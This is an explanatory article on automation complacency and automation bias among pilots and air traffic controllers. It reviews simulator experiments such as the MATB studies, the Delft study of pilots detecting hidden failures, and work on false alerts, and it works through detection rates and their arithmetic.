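# Automation complacency in pilots and air traffic controllers

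## What pilots and controllers monitor, and what complacency means

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise an automatic system to check it too little and so miss its failures. The idea comes from aviation. Airline pilots spend most of a flight watching equipment fly the aircraft, and air traffic controllers work with software that warns them when two aircraft may come too close. Since the late 1980s, psychologists have tested the idea in simulators, usually by measuring whether people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine does a task than when they do it themselves. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners are susceptible, and that the problem arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

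### The cockpit

*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998) defines automation as any device or system that does all or part of what a human operator used to do. An airliner has several such systems. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb, and the autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a speed. Both can take their targets from a computer called the flight management system. The crew enters the route into it before departure, and it calculates the track, the climb and the descent. An alerting system compares readings from the engines and other equipment with set limits, and lights a lamp or sounds a tone when a reading crosses a limit.

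Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, described flying as a set of nested control loops. In the innermost loop, a yaw damper suppresses a side-to-side oscillation that is usually too fast for a human to correct. The next loop out is the moment-to-moment steering of the aircraft, followed by navigation. The outermost loop consists of occasional large decisions, such as which airport to divert to. Automation had taken over the inner loops first, and they expected the outermost decisions to stay with the pilot.

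They also distinguished automated control, where the pilot monitors the machine, from automated monitoring, where the machine monitors the aircraft and the pilot. An airliner can have a lot of one and little of the other, but by 1980 it often had a lot of both. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and cautions on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the later 747.

The crew still has to watch the flight path, the aircraft's systems and each other. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, called this monitoring and cross-checking potentially the last line of defence. Monitoring is hard, partly because an autopilot can disconnect so gently that nobody feels it. Wiener and Curry described a Pan American 707 whose autopilot disengaged at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic. It entered a steep descending spiral and lost 30,000 feet before recovering.

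Pilots can miss a problem, or notice it and respond too slowly. Wiener and Curry took examples of both from a cockpit newsletter. On one flight, the device that levels the aircraft at a chosen altitude malfunctioned, and the aircraft descended well below the intended height without the pilots noticing the malfunction. On another, the autopilot turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The crew saw the wrong turn immediately, but the aircraft had swung through more than 45 degrees before the pilot acted. Wiener and Curry added that the reports were too brief to show how much of the trouble came from equipment failure and how much from pilots setting up the equipment badly or expecting the wrong thing of it. It is often hard to separate these causes. In another of their cases, the navigation system had no fault, but the crew had entered its starting position as a northern latitude when the aircraft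 was in the southern hemisphere. Nobody caught the error until after take-off, and the flight had to turn back.

Wiener later wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that newer cockpits had reduced pilots' visible physical work but required more planning, more choosing between alternatives and more monitoring. The equipment was also highly reliable, so a pilot could watch it for a very long time before finding a fault.

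### The control room

A controller's central task is to keep aircraft apart. In airspace between airports, the usual minimum under radar is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and a predicted or actual loss of that separation is a conflict. Two kinds of software help controllers find conflicts. Short-range conflict alert projects aircraft's radar tracks forward by a minute or two and flashes a warning when two aircraft will come too close, which leaves time for little more than an immediate instruction. A conflict probe uses flight plans as well as radar and looks much further ahead, up to about twenty minutes in the American version, so the controller can solve the problem early with a small change of route. Its predictions are less certain because the wind, the pilots and other controllers may all alter where an aircraft ends up over twenty minutes, and some of the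 predicted conflicts would never have happened.

Both tools pick out a pair of aircraft and leave the decision to the controller. Other designs give the computer more control. The National Research Council set out a ten-step scale of automation. At the lowest step, the computer offers no help. At step five, it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at step six it allows the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. At the highest step, it decides and acts without regard to the human.

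Even with an alert or a probe, the controller still has to look for conflicts that the software does not flag, and notice when the software or the radar picture has stopped working. Unflagged conflicts and system failures both appear among the first reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme to which pilots, controllers and others report hazards. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, reproduced a controller's account of two aircraft that nearly lost separation on the border of two sectors near Kansas City. Conflict alert did not operate because the control centre did not have track control of either aircraft. At Miami, radar processing and the "display frozen" indication both failed for five minutes, so controllers saw an apparently normal picture with no sign that it was out of date.

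In the Miami case, a controller could have watched the screen closely and still been misled, at least until the stationary targets began to look odd. A missed failure is therefore not always a sign of inattention. However, the National Research Council listed detecting rare, unexpected events among the things controllers do badly, and added that skilled operators in other systems share this weakness.

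### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists use the same few terms to describe detection by software and by people. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of aircraft pass through a sector and that 10 of those pairs are on course for a conflict. The base rate of conflicts is then 1 percent. If the alert sounds for 9 of the 10, those are hits, and the conflict it fails to flag is a miss. If it also sounds for 99 of the 990 harmless pairs, those are false alarms.

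| | Alert sounds | Alert silent |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict (10 pairs) | 9 hits | 1 miss |
| No conflict (990 pairs) | 99 false alarms | 891 correct silences |

The hit rate is 90 percent and the false-alarm rate is 10 percent, but only 9 of the 108 alerts were real, or one in twelve. Most alerts are false because the base rate is low, with harmless pairs far outnumbering dangerous ones. An engineer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss more real conflicts. Parasuraman and Riley observed in *Humans and Automation* (1997) that designers often set this trade-off without considering the base rate, and that people commonly neglect automation that gives too many false alarms.

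A controller who backs up the alert has to catch the conflicts it misses. The alert stays silent in 892 cases, and only one of them contains a conflict. Improving the software would make such cases even rarer. Anyone who monitors good automation is in the same position, because their job is to catch its few errors.

In most experiments on complacency the person is the detector and the signal is an automation failure, an occasion on which the automation does not do, detect or report what it should. A hit rate on its own can flatter. Somebody who reported a failure every few seconds would catch them all. Researchers therefore often combine the two rates in one index, such as the A′ that Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, used to score monitoring. With hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, and H at least as large as F,

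A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)].

On this index, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The conflict alert in the example scores about 0.94, even though eleven of every twelve warnings are false, because the index does not depend on the base rate.

### From a coding term to a research question

Complacency entered aviation research as a label that analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System used to sort incident reports. The system received 1,464 reports in its first three months. In a sample of the data, 62 percent of reports came from pilots and other aircrew and 34 percent from controllers. Prinzel traces the definition to the system's 1976 coding manual, which defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

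That phrase describes a causal chain in which a feeling leads to an assumption, and the assumption leads to a lapse in watching. An analyst reading a report after the event cannot observe any of these directly. The analyst can usually see that something was wrong and that the crew did not notice, and by then almost any assumption that all was well will look unjustified. The phrase may do little harm as a category for filing reports, but as an explanation it comes close to restating that the crew missed a problem.

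Wiener and Curry asked a testable question about when a person who monitors a system detects failures better, or worse, than a person who actively controls it. They also guessed at the role of reliability, the share of events that the automation handles correctly. Operators of very unreliable equipment would expect trouble and be practised at handling it, while operators of very reliable equipment would seldom need to handle any. They thought the insidious case was equipment of intermediate reliability, which works well enough to seem dependable and then fails when the operator is unprepared.

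A year later Wiener gave a paper, "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?", at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar. He defined complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". According to Prinzel, Wiener was struck by how often the word appeared in incident reports and accident analyses, and proposed that researchers begin studying complacency so that they could develop countermeasures. According to Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the term's use in safety investigations, Wiener's paper said that experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency, and that its effects included hurried checklists, shortcuts, poor judgement and failure to watch the instruments. The later experiments measure only the failure to watch the instruments.

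Everyday use in the industry stayed even looser. In January 1992 the Flight Safety Foundation (1992) published an article that described relatively quiet jet cockpits and wider, more comfortable seats as conducive to complacency. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, reports critics' objection that such usage replaces one broad term with another instead of breaking the behaviour into smaller parts, and so gives an illusion of understanding. The objection seems right about the loose usage, but whether it also applies to the research depends on how the researchers define the word.

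Wiener and Curry quoted a letter from an airline training manager who complained of "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers who had returned to the older 707 after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. The airline doubled their en-route training time. It is impossible to tell from the letter alone whether these pilots had stopped paying attention or were out of practice, so complacency needs to be distinguished from three related problems: fatigue, loss of manual skill and mode confusion. Fatigue impairs a pilot's work in general, including tasks done by hand, whereas complacency affects how a pilot monitors automation and can occur in someone fully rested. A pilot who has lost manual skill may spot an automation failure at once but fly badly after taking over. A pilot who is confused about which mode is active may be watching the automation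 closely but with a mistaken idea of what it is set to do.

### A definition that experiments can use

Two decades after Wiener's paper, Prinzel still found little consensus on what complacency is or how best to measure it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 working definition has three parts. A person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than some standard requires, and the system's performance observably suffers, typically because the person misses a malfunction or reacts to it very late. This definition covers only behaviour and its result, and no longer mentions self-satisfaction or suspicion.

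Under this definition, a pilot who hardly glances at the autopilot during ten years without a failure does not meet the third condition until the day it first fails, even though the pilot's habits have not changed. The second condition poses a harder problem because it requires a standard for how often to check the automation, and researchers dispute what that standard should be.

To satisfy all three parts, an experimenter would have to record where people look or which displays they consult, compare that record with a standard, and link the shortfall to the failures they missed. Most experiments do less than this. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 non-pilots on a flight simulation, defined complacency simply as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. A more careful definition, based largely on the experiment of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), describes the complacency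 effect as how much worse people are at detecting malfunctions when a task is automated than when they do it manually.

Comparing detection under automation with detection by hand matters because a malfunction may be hard to see under any conditions. If people catch 50 percent of engine faults with the automation on, that figure alone isn't evidence of complacency. If the same people catch 80 percent by hand, the difference of 30 percentage points needs explaining. Even then, the experimenter has measured only detection and has inferred how people monitored. Someone who looked at the gauge every two minutes can get the same score as someone who looked every ten seconds but failed to take in the reading, though only the first monitored too seldom. Working by hand may also give people information they don't get from watching, in which case detection would fall under automation even if they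 looked just as often.

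## Laboratory evidence that people detect fewer failures under automation

Most later work on complacency goes back to *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reported two experiments with 40 people in all. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the first experiment, which tested 24 people aged 19 to 43, none of whom were pilots.

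### The 1993 experiment

Participants worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a simplified flight simulation that shows several cockpit-like tasks in separate windows on one screen. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target at the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they kept two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off. Occasionally a pump stopped working for a minute. The third task was to watch four gauges showing engine temperature and pressure. Each pointer normally moved slightly around the middle of its scale, and a malfunction shifted it to one side.

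Participants always did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while a computer routine monitored the gauges. When the routine detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the routine corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the displaced pointer and press the key for that gauge. If the participant did not respond within ten seconds, the gauge reset and the experimenters counted a miss.

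Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. At high reliability, the automated routine caught 14 of them (87.5 percent) and left two for the participant. At low reliability, it caught nine (56.25 percent) and left seven. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the low level as 52 percent, which must be an error, because no whole number out of 16 rounds to 52 percent.

For half of the participants, the automation routine's reliability was constant, high for some and low for others. For the other half it was variable, switching between high and low every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. The experimenters turned the routine off for the last 20 minutes of the fourth session to simulate a complete breakdown.

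Parasuraman and colleagues varied the consistency of the automation as well as its level because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. They therefore predicted that the two groups would detect failures equally well at first, then diverge as the constant group settled into its view.

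The variable-reliability and constant-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group caught more failures in each of the next eleven. Its detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. According to the 2010 review, participants detected an average of 82 percent of automation failures over the session under variable reliability and 33 percent under constant reliability.

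### Constant against variable, and automatic against manual

The groups that detected 33 and 82 percent of failures were both working with automation, so the difference between them shows that people monitor an unchanging routine much worse than a changing one. Measuring the complacency effect requires comparing the 33 percent with a detection rate from manual work.

A summary by Parasuraman and three co-workers, published in Morrison's *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993), reports that participants detected about 32 percent of malfunctions under automation and over 75 percent when they did the gauge task manually. The 2010 review gives the manual rate as above 70 percent. Either way, the gap is around 40 percentage points, which is very large for a task this simple. The variable-reliability group detected 82 percent, no worse than the manual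 rate, so in this experiment the complacency effect appeared only under constant reliability.

In this experiment, "manually" meant only that no automated routine was also checking the gauges. Participants looked at the same gauges and pressed the same keys with or without the routine. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot also gains the feel of the controls, but participants had no such information in either condition, so its loss could not have caused the drop in detection.

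The manual comparison is weaker than the comparison between the two automated groups. The manual figure appears to come from a short practice period at the start, whereas the automated figures come from the two hours that followed. The instructions also changed. During training, the experimenters asked participants to give all three tasks equal attention. Before the automated blocks, they told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the gauges would now be automated, but warned that the automated routine was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it and catch what it missed. A participant who then looked at the gauges less often was partly following instructions.

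Either problem could account for some of the 40-point difference between automatic and manual control, but not for the difference between 33 and 82 percent, because both of those groups heard the same instructions and worked for the same time. Parasuraman and colleagues described their results as the first unconfounded evidence of complacency's effect on performance. That description fits the comparison between constant and variable reliability better than the one between automatic and manual control.

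They did rule out several other explanations for the gap between the groups. The variable group's reaction times were no slower, so it was not trading speed for accuracy. The two groups did about equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the variable group was not neglecting its other work either.

In the second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave people no task except watching the gauges. Detection was nearly perfect, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The displaced pointers were evidently easy to see for anyone who was looking, and people missed them only when they also had other tasks to do by hand.

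### A replication with the gauges in the centre

Participants in the early studies may have missed failures simply because they were looking elsewhere on the display. The gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the tracking and fuel windows in the middle.

In *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (1997), Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this by moving the gauges to the centre. Twelve non-pilots completed four half-hour sessions over two days. For six of them, the automation's reliability stayed at 87.5 percent, and for the other six it alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent. Monitoring was again poor under constant reliability and good under variable reliability, and neither group showed signs of sacrificing one task for another.

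Groups of six are very small, and all of these experiments came from the same circle of researchers, but an effect that shows up in groups this small is probably not subtle. The result also means that moving a display to the middle of the screen does not solve the problem. However, a person can fail to take in something in the centre of view, and superimposing the gauges on the tracking task is a stricter test of that.

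### Thackray and Touchstone's null result

Before the 1993 paper, two researchers at the Federal Aviation Administration's Civil Aeromedical Institute looked for the same effect in a simulated air traffic control task and did not find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students monitor a console built to resemble a radar unit. It showed 16 aircraft moving along two flight paths that did not cross. Over two hours, the students had to report 24 occasions when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which might or might not mean a conflict, and 12 occasions when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude reading.

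Half of the students had a computer aid that announced pairs of aircraft at the same altitude. The aid failed once in the first half-hour and once near the end. The other half saw the same traffic without an aid, so the researchers could compare how well the two groups detected the same events.

Aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed (two for each of 20 students), and unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. All the misses in both groups came in the last half-hour. The aid slowed students down at its first failure, when aided students took an average of 28 seconds to find the conflict and unaided students took 14. At the second failure the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, and the difference was not significant. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted the opposite, that dependence on the aid would grow during the session.

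At the second failure, 15 of 20 aided students and 16 of 20 unaided students found the conflict. With so few students, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 31 percentage points worse with the aid to about 21 points better. The study is therefore compatible with a moderate complacency effect, but not with one as large as the 40 points in the MATB.

The two experiments also differed in ways that make their results conflict less than they seem to. Thackray and Touchstone's students had no separate manual task competing for their attention, and neither did the participants in the second 1993 experiment, who also did well. The experimenters also told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job. Thackray and Touchstone suspected that this had kept the students motivated, and the aided and unaided groups rated their own effort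 and attentiveness similarly.

The two tasks also allowed different amounts of time to respond. A conflict stayed on the radar screen for 90 seconds, while a displaced pointer in the MATB lasted ten. The displays are too different to compare the times directly, but a response after 14 seconds counts as a slow hit in the radar task and would count as a miss in the MATB. Some of the misses recorded in the MATB may therefore be late detections.

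Thackray and Touchstone concluded that complacency might not be a serious problem over relatively short periods of computer-aided monitoring. They said that studying the question in real control rooms, where failures would be extremely rare, might require long field studies.

### Whether rare failures are enough to explain the misses

Automation leaves people with fewer malfunctions to detect. Someone monitoring the MATB gauges unaided has to catch all 16 malfunctions in a block, but only two remain when the automated routine handles 87.5 percent of them. Vigilance researchers have long known that people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. This effect alone may explain the fall in detection, without a special theory of complacency. People might do just as badly without automation if only two malfunctions occurred in ten minutes.

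This objection does not explain the difference in detection between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups. Over the 100 minutes before the breakdown, each person in the variable group faced 45 automation failures. In the constant group, people with high-reliability automation faced 20 and those with low-reliability automation faced 70, an average of 45. Detection therefore differed greatly between the two groups even though their overall failure rate was the same.

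Parasuraman and colleagues also argued from a comparison within the constant group. The people at low reliability had three and a half times as many failures to find as the people at high reliability, yet the two subgroups did not differ significantly, which the researchers called somewhat surprising. The argument is weaker than it sounds because each subgroup had only a handful of members, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

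The final 20 minutes are more informative because the routine was off and participants in both groups had to detect every malfunction themselves, which made the base rates identical. The constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group. It may have improved because signals were more frequent, or because participants noticed that the routine had stopped working. The remaining gap must come from something that carried over from the earlier blocks.

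Thackray and Touchstone's null result also bears on whether rarity by itself produces misses. Their unaided students had 24 pairs of aircraft to find in two hours, and their aided students had only two to find on their own, so the aided students should have done clearly worse if rarity were enough. However, they were also responding to 22 alerts and watching for the Xs, which may have kept them scanning.

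Some of the 40-point gap in detection between automatic and manual control could still be an ordinary effect of rare signals. A clean test would use a manual condition with two malfunctions in ten minutes, done alongside tracking and fuel management. The manual rate of 70 to 75 percent does not seem to come from such a condition.

Several studies have since varied the automation's reliability. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) tested a range of levels and found that participants detected a smaller share of failures as reliability rose. In Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), the automation failed once, and only about half of the participants detected the failure when they had multiple tasks to perform. A single failure is closer to cockpit conditions than seven failures every ten minutes, because participants had no earlier failure to learn from. But each person contributes only one hit or miss,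 so the result cannot show whether half the participants were poor monitors or all of them were looking about half the time.

*Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) gives the most detailed figures. Sixty-five engineering students worked on the MATB for three ten-minute blocks. One group had no alarm. The other four had an alarm that lit up when there was a malfunction, but the student still had to find the gauge and reset it. The table shows how many of the malfunctions missed by the alarm were caught by the students. The last column shows the share of all malfunctions caught by either the alarm or the student, assuming that students responded correctly to every alarm.

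| Alarm reliability | Failures per block | Failures that students detected | Alarm and student together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 5 | 75% | 92% |
| 75% | 4 | 71% | 93% |
| 87.5% | 2 | 58% | 95% |
| 93.75% | 1 | 51% | 97% |

Detection falls steadily down the table, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The 51 percent in the bottom row comes from 13 students, who caught 20 of 39 failures. The trend agrees with May's result and with Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring declined as reliability rose. Singh and colleagues also found that high constant reliability made complacency worse. Together, these results make it fairly likely that the level of reliability matters and that the 1993 subgroups were too small to show it.

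More reliable automation leaves fewer failures to find, so the pattern in this table could arise because people come to trust a good system or because they are bad at spotting rare events. The trend with reliability therefore cannot settle the base-rate objection. The comparison between constant and variable reliability at equal failure rates is better evidence that something other than the rarity of failures affects detection.

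### What the misses cost the person and the machine together

The values in the last column of the table rise while the students' own detection falls. A system can be safer even if people catch only a third or a half of the automation's failures, and it is easy to work out when this is the case.

Suppose the automation handles a share r of the malfunctions correctly, and the person detects a share d of those it does not. Between them they deal with

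r + (1 − r)d

of all malfunctions. At the high reliability level in the 1993 experiment, r is about 0.88. If d is 0.33, the joint rate is 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.33, or about 0.92. A person working by hand catches about 0.70. The complacent monitor and the imperfect routine together beat the attentive person alone by a wide margin.

To find the point at which automation stops helping, set the joint rate equal to the manual rate m and solve for r:

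r = (m − d) / (1 − d).

If people catch 70 percent of malfunctions by hand (m = 0.70) and 33 percent of those the routine misses (d = 0.33), the pair breaks even with a person working alone at a reliability of about 0.55. The low level in the 1993 experiment, 0.5625, was almost the same. On these figures, the routine handled more than half of the malfunctions, but the pair did barely better than a person alone because the person had stopped catching most of the rest. The break-even point is sensitive to the manual rate, rising to about 0.63 if people catch 75 percent by hand and to 0.70 if they catch 80 percent.

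The joint rate also obscures how much complacency affects the detection of malfunctions that the routine misses. If the routine is 87.5 percent reliable, it handles 140 of 160 malfunctions. A person with d at 0.33 catches about 7 of the remaining 20 and lets 13 through. That is far fewer than the 48 that a person would miss working entirely by hand, but a person who backed up the routine as well as they work by hand would miss only 6. Complacency therefore roughly doubles the number of malfunctions that nobody catches, while the joint rate falls only from 96 to 92 percent. All of the additional misses occur when the routine has already failed and the person is the last safeguard. If those cases are also the unusual or dangerous ones, a simple count understates the harm.

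The formula assumes that the automation raises no false alarms. This is reasonable for the MATB routine, which corrected faults by itself, but not for a conflict alert whose warnings are mostly false. For such an alert, r should count only the warnings that the person acts on.

The table suggests that the other assumption, that d stays fixed as r changes, is false. But in Onnasch and colleagues' data, the students' detection fell too slowly as the alarms improved to cancel the gain from a better alarm. When the alarms' detections are included, all four alarm groups also detected more malfunctions than the students who worked by hand. By the last block, the four groups no longer differed significantly from one another.

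Onnasch and colleagues recorded eye movements and found that students with the least reliable alarm looked at the gauges about as long as students with no alarm. They kept detecting failures by taking attention from the tracking task, which lost them an early lead in tracking. This is partly in line with a meta-analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon, who concluded that automation below about 70 percent reliability is worse than none. Above that level, automation frees attention for other work, and the students with the two most reliable alarms looked less at the gauges and more at the tracking task.

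A very high r gives no protection when the automation stops altogether, because r then drops to zero and the joint rate is whatever the person can detect alone. With r at 0.99 and d at 0.33, the person and the automation together catch more than 99 percent of malfunctions on an ordinary day, while the person alone catches 33 percent just after a breakdown. The real figure after a breakdown would probably be somewhat higher, because the constant group improved once the automation was off. But that group did not get back to the variable group's level in the 20 minutes it had, and Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could limit performance after a total failure in the same way even if the automation had been at least 99 percent reliable.

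## What experienced pilots miss in flight simulators

The people who missed gauge failures in the main MATB experiments were students and other non-pilots. Pilots have more practice at scanning instruments and know how serious a missed failure can be, so several researchers have tested them too. Some of these studies used pilots without much experience, and some had no manual condition for comparison.

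### Pilots with a few hundred hours

Singh and colleagues (1998) tested pilots who had flown an average of about 440 hours. The pilots detected more automation failures than non-pilots did, but they still showed the complacency effect, catching fewer malfunctions when the task was automated than when they did it by hand.

Experience protects people from complacency only if it reduces how much their detection rate falls under automation, and the pilots' higher score is not enough to establish this. Someone used to reading engine instruments may catch more malfunctions both with and without automation, but still lose as much when the automation comes on. Suppose a non-pilot's detection rate falls from 70 percent by hand to 30 percent under automation, while a pilot's falls from 90 to 50. The pilot does better in both conditions, but the complacency effect is 40 percentage points for both people.

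Galster and Parasuraman (2001) used a more realistic task. In a simulator, they tested general aviation pilots, who mostly fly light aircraft outside the airlines. The pilots were also qualified to fly on instruments in cloud. They detected fewer engine malfunctions with an engine alerting system, of the kind airliners carry, than without one, even though such systems are meant to help crews notice more.

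Neither group was very experienced by airline standards. In the United States, a pilot normally needs 250 hours for a commercial licence and 1,500 for the certificate that an airline captain must hold. An airline pilot can fly more than 440 hours in a year. Total hours may also be the wrong measure. Light aircraft rarely had automatic engine monitoring when these experiments took place, so a competent pilot could still be a beginner at supervising it. Wiener and others were worried about people who have watched the same reliable system for years. These two experiments show that a few hundred hours of flying do not remove the complacency effect, but they provide much less evidence about long-serving airline captains.

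### Airline pilots and problems that an autopilot hides

*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), a study at Delft University of Technology, compared manual and automatic control in 20 professional pilots (nine captains, ten first officers and one second officer). They flew a moving simulator set up as a Piper Seneca, a light twin-propeller aircraft, and spoke aloud as if to a co-pilot, calling out anything odd.

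Each pilot faced two problems, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. In one, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice built up and weakened the elevator, the surface that controls pitch, so the nose slowly rose. No warning light or message alerted the pilots to either problem.

The autopilot worked correctly in both cases, but a working autopilot can hide what is happening to the aircraft. When the left engine fails, the aircraft tends to roll and turn left. The autopilot steers right to hold the heading, so the pilot sees much less of the roll that would have revealed the failure. In the icing case, it pushes the nose back down. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023), the thesis behind the experiment, calls this masking. It quotes official guidance for small aircraft that asks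 pilots to consider switching the autopilot off when they can see ice, because it may hide changes they would otherwise feel through the controls.

The pilots eventually noticed every problem. The table gives the average time they took and the cue each pilot named afterwards as the first sign of trouble.

| Problem | Control | Average time to notice | First cue, with number of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
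| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 seconds | Engine pressure gauge (13), falling airspeed (5), aircraft motion (2) |
| Engine failure | Manual | 20.8 seconds | Aircraft motion and the need to correct it (13), engine pressure gauge (7) |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 seconds | Movement of the control column (12), aircraft starting to stall (8) |
| Icing | Manual | 69.8 seconds | Nose tending to rise, so that the pilot had to keep trimming it down (20) |

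For the engine failure, the two averages differ by about a third of a second, which is far from statistically significant. The cues differed much more, as pilots flying by hand mostly felt the aircraft roll and turn, while most of those using the autopilot saw the pressure gauge drop. Van den Eijkel and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the autopilot freed attention for the engine instruments, which made up for the missing motion. They add that the simulator's lack of an autothrottle may also have helped, because even in automatic flight the pilots set engine power themselves and had a reason to watch the airspeed.

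Flying by hand seemed to help pilots notice icing, which had no gauge of its own. They noticed it about eight seconds sooner on average than with the autopilot on, but this is weak evidence on its own. The p-value was 0.058, just above the usual limit of 0.05, and the researchers counted anything below 0.06 as marginally significant. The difference in late detections seems more important. Eight pilots on autopilot noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall (its wings were losing lift), compared with two when flying by hand.

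In automatic flight, the main clue to the ice was the control column, which moved forward as the autopilot countered the rising nose. Only two of the 13 pilots who rested their hands on the column failed to notice the ice before the stall, compared with six of the seven who kept their hands off it. Pilots with their hands on the column detected the icing 23 seconds earlier on average, a statistically significant difference. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, and the more watchful ones may have been the ones who kept them on the column.

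This clue exists only where the autopilot physically moves the pilot's controls. Most aircraft in service have such controls, but they are becoming less common in newer designs. Pilots can also overlook the movement. In the engine failure, the autopilot turned the column 30 degrees to the right, and 13 pilots had their hands on it, but nobody named this as the first sign.

The two late detections in manual flight suggest that pilots don't always feel a problem even when they are flying the aircraft themselves. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think these pilots unconsciously corrected the rising nose by pushing forward or adjusting the trim, the setting that holds the nose steady without constant pressure on the column. These corrections would have hidden the problem from them, much as the autopilot had done. Other pilots guarded against this by letting go for a moment to see what the aircraft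 would do.

Earlier experiments had also disagreed about whether manual control helps people notice problems. According to van den Eijkel and colleagues, people who actively controlled a simple tracking task noticed a change in its behaviour sooner than people who only watched. In simulated large jets, however, Ephrath and Curry found in 1977 that those watching noticed deviations from the flight path sooner, possibly because flying by hand took so much effort. Manual control provides information through the hands but takes up attention, so whether it helps depends on the problem and on how hard the aircraft is to fly.

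The Delft result contradicts the complacency effect less than it first appears to. Each pilot flew eight flights of 8 to 12 minutes, and six of the eight contained a fault. Pilots who meet faults that often have good reason to keep looking for them. In these alert pilots, masking delayed detection little or not at all when a gauge showed the problem, but the experiment did not test pilots who had flown for months without a fault.

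### Automation bias

Some cockpit automation alerts the crew to problems or recommends actions, and these messages can be missing or wrong. Research on the resulting errors developed under a separate name, automation bias. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it as the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People rely on the aid instead of looking for themselves. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert or recommendation.

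Complacency is about how closely someone monitors an automated system, while automation bias is about how someone uses an aid's output to make a decision. The two overlap in omission errors. If an alerting system fails to report an overheating engine and the pilot does not notice the problem, a researcher could classify the error as either complacency or automation bias.

The word complacency fits commission errors badly. Suppose the system reports a fire that does not exist and the pilot shuts the engine down. This pilot was attending to the display and responded at once. The pilot may not have looked at the other engine instruments, which is again too little checking, or may have seen normal readings on them and given them less weight than the warning. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several of these experiments, treats these as competing explanations. They have different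 remedies, since reminding pilots to look at the instruments will not help one who looked and still believed the warning.

### Wrong engines and false fires

The earliest of these pilot studies, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), simulated an engine problem in which crews had to decide whether to shut an engine down. Some crews used a paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that automatically sensed the state of the aircraft. Of the crews using the electronic checklist, 75 percent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those using paper.

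Unlike most research on airline crews, this experiment had a comparison group doing the same job with less automation. A quarter of the crews using the paper checklist got it wrong, which shows that the situation was confusing even without automatic sensing. Only the difference of 50 percentage points between the groups can be due to the electronic checklist. The round percentages suggest that few crews took part, so the true size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment also measured wrong actions, so it cannot show whether automation made crews slower to notice that something had failed.

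For the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues recruited pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic screens replace most of the dials. Unlike many of the participants in the general aviation experiments, these pilots used such automation at work. They flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The automation sometimes failed to do or report something, and the pilots missed up to 55 percent of these failures.

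The trips also included a false engine-fire message. Before flying, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The other indicators did not support the message, but every pilot acted on it and shut the engine down. (Aviation Today gives the proportion as "virtually all".)

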